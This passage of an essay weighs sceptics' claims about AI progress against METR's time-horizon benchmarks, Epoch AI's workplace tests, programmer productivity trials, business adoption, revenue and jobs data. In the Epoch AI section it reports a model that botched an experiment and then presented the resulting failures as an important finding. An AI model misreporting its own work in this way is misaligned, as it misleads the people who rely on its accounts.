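Newport responded to the chart in May 2026, after METR added Mythos. He called the benchmark well designed and the coding tools "very impressive", but he denied that the benchmark measured AI's abilities in general. Companies had spent about two years tuning models for programming. They had also built elaborate coding harnesses, full of rules that programmers had written by hand, and he thought these explained most of the latest leap. He compared AI progress to exploring a river, where finding one tributary navigable for a hundred miles doesn't help explorers predict how far they can travel up the next.

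METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it writes that a time horizon reflects what a new hire or freelance contractor could do, not an experienced employee who knows the project. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But METR measured horizons in other fields too and found similar exponential trends, though from different starting levels. These trends are hard to reconcile with Newport's claim that progress in programming is no evidence of progress elsewhere.

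Newport's explanation of the leap is only partly convincing. METR does choose a suitable harness (which it calls a scaffold) for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. The options include commercial products such as Claude Code and simpler general-purpose harnesses such as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Measuring how much the harness contributes would require testing the same model with different harnesses, and Newport cites no such comparison.

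Newport also says the chart was flat until reasoning models arrived, because earlier models could do almost nothing that it measures. He was looking at a linear scale, where steady doubling always looks flat at first. Greenblatt's historical doubling time of 210 days includes years of growth before post-training became the industry's main method.

Newport contrasts METR's chart with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He describes the index's rise as linear and "slow and steady", although it covers the same models that rose steeply on METR's chart. But the two charts use different kinds of scale. METR's formula treats ability as the logarithm of the time horizon, so a linear rise in ability means exponential growth in hours. Epoch AI fits similar curves to calculate its index, so a straight line there is compatible with the exponential rise on METR's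 chart.

Epoch AI also found that progress on the index and on other measures clearly sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warned that programming and mathematics dominate the available tests, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

There are signs of further acceleration since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

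### Tasks that need judgment

On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which addressed Newport's complaint more directly. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and open-ended ones without a simple right answer.

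Models kept improving exponentially on the checkable tasks, but they did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

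The gap may be even larger in ordinary office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For the same models, benchmarks implied an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived his benchmark figures from Epoch AI's index, not directly from METR's measurements, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution. He also lists the objection that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible.

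Newport predicted much of this unevenness in 2025, when he argued that reinforcement learning would work best where a computer can check the answer. He was less successful in predicting the pace, since even narrow gains can come very quickly.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the day METR published its update, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib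 communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that further computer checks confirmed it.

Newport could reply that he had already made an exception for mathematics. A Lean proof is about as checkable as any answer can be, so this one doesn't refute his claim that post-training brings narrow gains. It is strong evidence against the idea that those gains must be incremental, however, since mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. Post-training may not explain the whole advance, because pre-training was improving too, as the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November show. But Newport's forecast of gradual progress ruled out an advance of this size from either stage.

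The proof also makes it harder to call the reasoning of the largest models a "brittle mirage". Nobody could have trained Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Zhao and colleagues could answer that Claude combined familiar steps in a way close enough to its training data, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what that data contains, so their answer would be hard to test.

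By September 2026 Newport was arguing that scaling language models will not produce superintelligence. This claim is about how far one method can eventually go, whereas his 2025 essay forecast how quickly AI would improve over the next few years. Fast progress is evidence against the forecast, but it could continue for a long time and still stop short of superintelligence. The Riemann proof does not settle the later claim, because it came in a field where a computer can check the work. Superintelligence would also need to be better than people at the tasks where models still do poorly on METR's tests.

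## Evidence from business use, revenue and jobs

Marcus doubted that better benchmark scores were helping the companies that paid for AI very much. He told Newport he did not hear many of them calling 2025 models "a lot more useful to them than 2024 models".

Marcus's remark is one critic's impression of what other people had not told him, and it includes no count of companies or measure of their work. He was also speaking in August 2025, when o3 was only four months old. Large companies typically need nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use, so few of them could have known yet how useful the 2025 models were. He may still have been right, but testing his remark requires measurements of actual work, and most of the good ones come from programming.

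### METR's trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

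The programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left little for AI to add, and the projects had very high standards. The trial compared work with and without AI, rather than 2025 models with 2024 models, so it can't show whether progress had slowed. It does show that programmers can misjudge the value of these tools by 39 percentage points even after many hours of using them. That is a problem for anyone who relies on companies' reports about AI, favourable or not.

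METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results, where a minus sign means that AI saved time:

| Programmers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

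Both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any change. The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off.

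### The models of November 2025

Within about three months, programmers were reporting experiences that contradicted Marcus's remark. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, collected accounts of a sudden improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of such agents, found that they kept correctly completing jobs he thought would take him months. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, cleaned up a large dataset for a friend and reckoned he would once have charged $350,000 for the work.

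These are personal stories from people who enjoy trying new tools, and METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust their sense of time saved. But people are less likely to be wrong about whether they finished a program than about how much time they saved, and Woolf initially expected the agents to fail. Willison's explanation is also compatible with part of Newport's argument. Willison thought the models had improved incrementally until they crossed "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder problems. Gradual progress on a benchmark can therefore abruptly change what people use a model for.

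It is less clear whether employers benefit as much as individual programmers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites the company Faros AI's automatically collected records of 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted until May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster. The review warrants some caution because it says METR's second trial left the original estimate essentially unchanged, when the estimate for returning programmers had gone from a slowdown to a speedup. Still, if the Faros figures are right, part of the time that programmers save by writing code faster goes into checking and repairing it.

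AI companies are the heaviest users. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR's Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree. Becker and colleagues had already avoided counting lines because AI can write longer code that does the same thing.

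### The 95% figure

A week after the essay appeared, newspapers and broadcasters reported a claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Newport said on the radio, according to WGLT's transcript, that the number did not surprise him "at all", because language models were still too unreliable to be given control of business software.

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They found that 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one to use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75%.

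Challapally and colleagues also defined success loosely. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit, and they described their figures as only "directionally accurate". In Fortune, Estrada (2025) described the successful 5% as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth, which is a much stricter standard.

General-purpose chatbots did far better in the same report. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had put one to use. People at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used their own AI tools for work, often without permission. One corporate lawyer, whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, still used ChatGPT for drafting, even though the vendor said its tool used the same underlying technology. If the vendor was telling the truth, the difference in usefulness was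 not due to the underlying model.

Challapally and colleagues blame most failures on tools that don't remember feedback or fit into existing work. This partly supports Newport, since a model that repeats the same mistake every day has a real limitation. But the research covers only January to June 2025 and has no earlier survey for comparison, so a 75% failure rate could have been better or worse than in 2024.

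### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

By late 2026, models were much stronger. Epoch AI tested them on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. They stress that this is "still a failed task", because a manager would have sent every piece of work back.

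Some of the failures would have embarrassed a competent researcher. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

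This is good evidence for part of the sceptics' case. Newport and Marcus said that high benchmark scores might not carry over to ordinary jobs, and here two models with nearly the same benchmark score were 17 points apart on real work, and both fell short. It is poor evidence for a plateau, because a pass/fail test doesn't measure improvement below the pass mark. A model that went from 30% to 80% would fail both times, and its user would still have to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch AI had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and its staff now partly automate that step.

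### When customers don't want the best model

A complaint similar to Marcus's came up again in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore*, reported that customers' spending on the model was levelling off. Sina's *高价AI模型Fable5需求停滞，平价模型正颠覆行业惯例* (2026), citing data on 70,000 companies, reported that Fable 5 made up only 11% of business spending on Anthropic's models in roughly the first two months after its release.

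Programmers were avoiding Fable even though it was an improvement. Breunig (2026), in *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch*, called it "incredible", but found cheaper models good enough for most code. GLM 5.2, a rival released in the same week, cost about a ninth as much. He used Fable to work out a design, then GLM for the routine coding. He also thought that Anthropic's access controls and data-retention rules had scared some companies away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly thought Fable's successor no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but well worth using on difficult, complex or long tasks. By November, the best model was no longer worth its price for many tasks, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

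Slow adoption alone therefore can't show that capabilities have levelled off. A company that wants its meetings summarised gains almost nothing from a model that can also do research mathematics. Even a company that would gain may adopt slowly because of price, security rules or the months it takes to reorganise its work. Marcus could have been right about what businesses were telling him while the models were improving quickly.

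### Market forecasts and spending

Ed Zitron, a technology analyst and podcaster, told Newport that generative AI was a fifty-billion-dollar market, "not a trillion-dollar market". Marcus agreed, but said it might reach a hundred billion. Neither gave a date for his forecast or explained which sales should count.

It matters which companies' sales are counted, because the same money passes through several of them. A programmer pays Cursor, Cursor pays Anthropic for the use of Claude, and Anthropic pays a cloud company for computing power. Adding up all three companies' revenue would count part of the programmer's subscription three times. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoids this, though it leaves out Google, Microsoft and all other companies.

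OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was bringing in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic said in April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion. Together they were already above Zitron's fifty billion, though well below Marcus's upper figure. But annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it far exceeds actual annual revenue when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's had been only about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it had earned much less than $30 billion over the previous twelve months. Zitron's number still looks too low, unless sales fell sharply afterwards. His claim that this was not a trillion-dollar market was still true in the spring. Industry analysts have since started to plan for one. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the "first trillion dollars of AI revenue" will come from a few sectors,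 such as finance and chip design, where the best models pay for themselves, but it gives no date either.

Zitron was more worried about costs. He calculated that the seven largest American technology companies had put $560 billion of capital spending into AI over 18 months and earned only about $35 billion from it, a ratio of 16 to 1. This ratio overstates the gap, because a data centre earns money for years after it is built. If the equipment lasts five years on average, the yearly cost is $112 billion against yearly revenue of about $23 billion, or roughly 5 to 1. The gap is still large, and Newport had good reason to ask on the radio how AI companies would ever earn enough to cover it.

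Spending has since risen too. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta announced plans for a combined total of about $500 billion in capital spending that year, most of it for AI. That is nearly as much in 12 months as Zitron had counted for seven companies in 18. AI revenue has grown faster than spending, from a much smaller base, but the spring figures for OpenAI and Anthropic would cover only about a tenth of what the three companies planned to spend.

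However, high revenue does not prove that AI models are still improving. In the MIT report, workers at over 90% of companies used AI tools, but only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Vendors could have more than doubled the number of paying companies without improving their models. Sales can also grow because prices fall or because someone builds a better product around an old model. To use revenue as evidence about capabilities, one would need to know how much of the growth came from work that earlier models could not do.

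### Jobs

Newport doubted Amodei's May 2025 warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within five years. That period has not ended, so nobody can yet show that Amodei was wrong.

The early evidence favours Newport. Challapally and colleagues found few layoffs from generative AI in the first half of 2025, mainly in customer support, software engineering and administration. The executives they interviewed disagreed about how hiring would change over the next three to five years. In March 2026, economists at Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but found tentative signs that employers had slowed hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into those occupations.

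The slower hiring matters most here because Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs. A company can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, which would barely affect the unemployment rate at first. The company also wouldn't need a model that meets Epoch AI's employee standard. If a senior analyst can correct a model's flawed draft faster than a trainee's, the company may decide not to hire the trainee.
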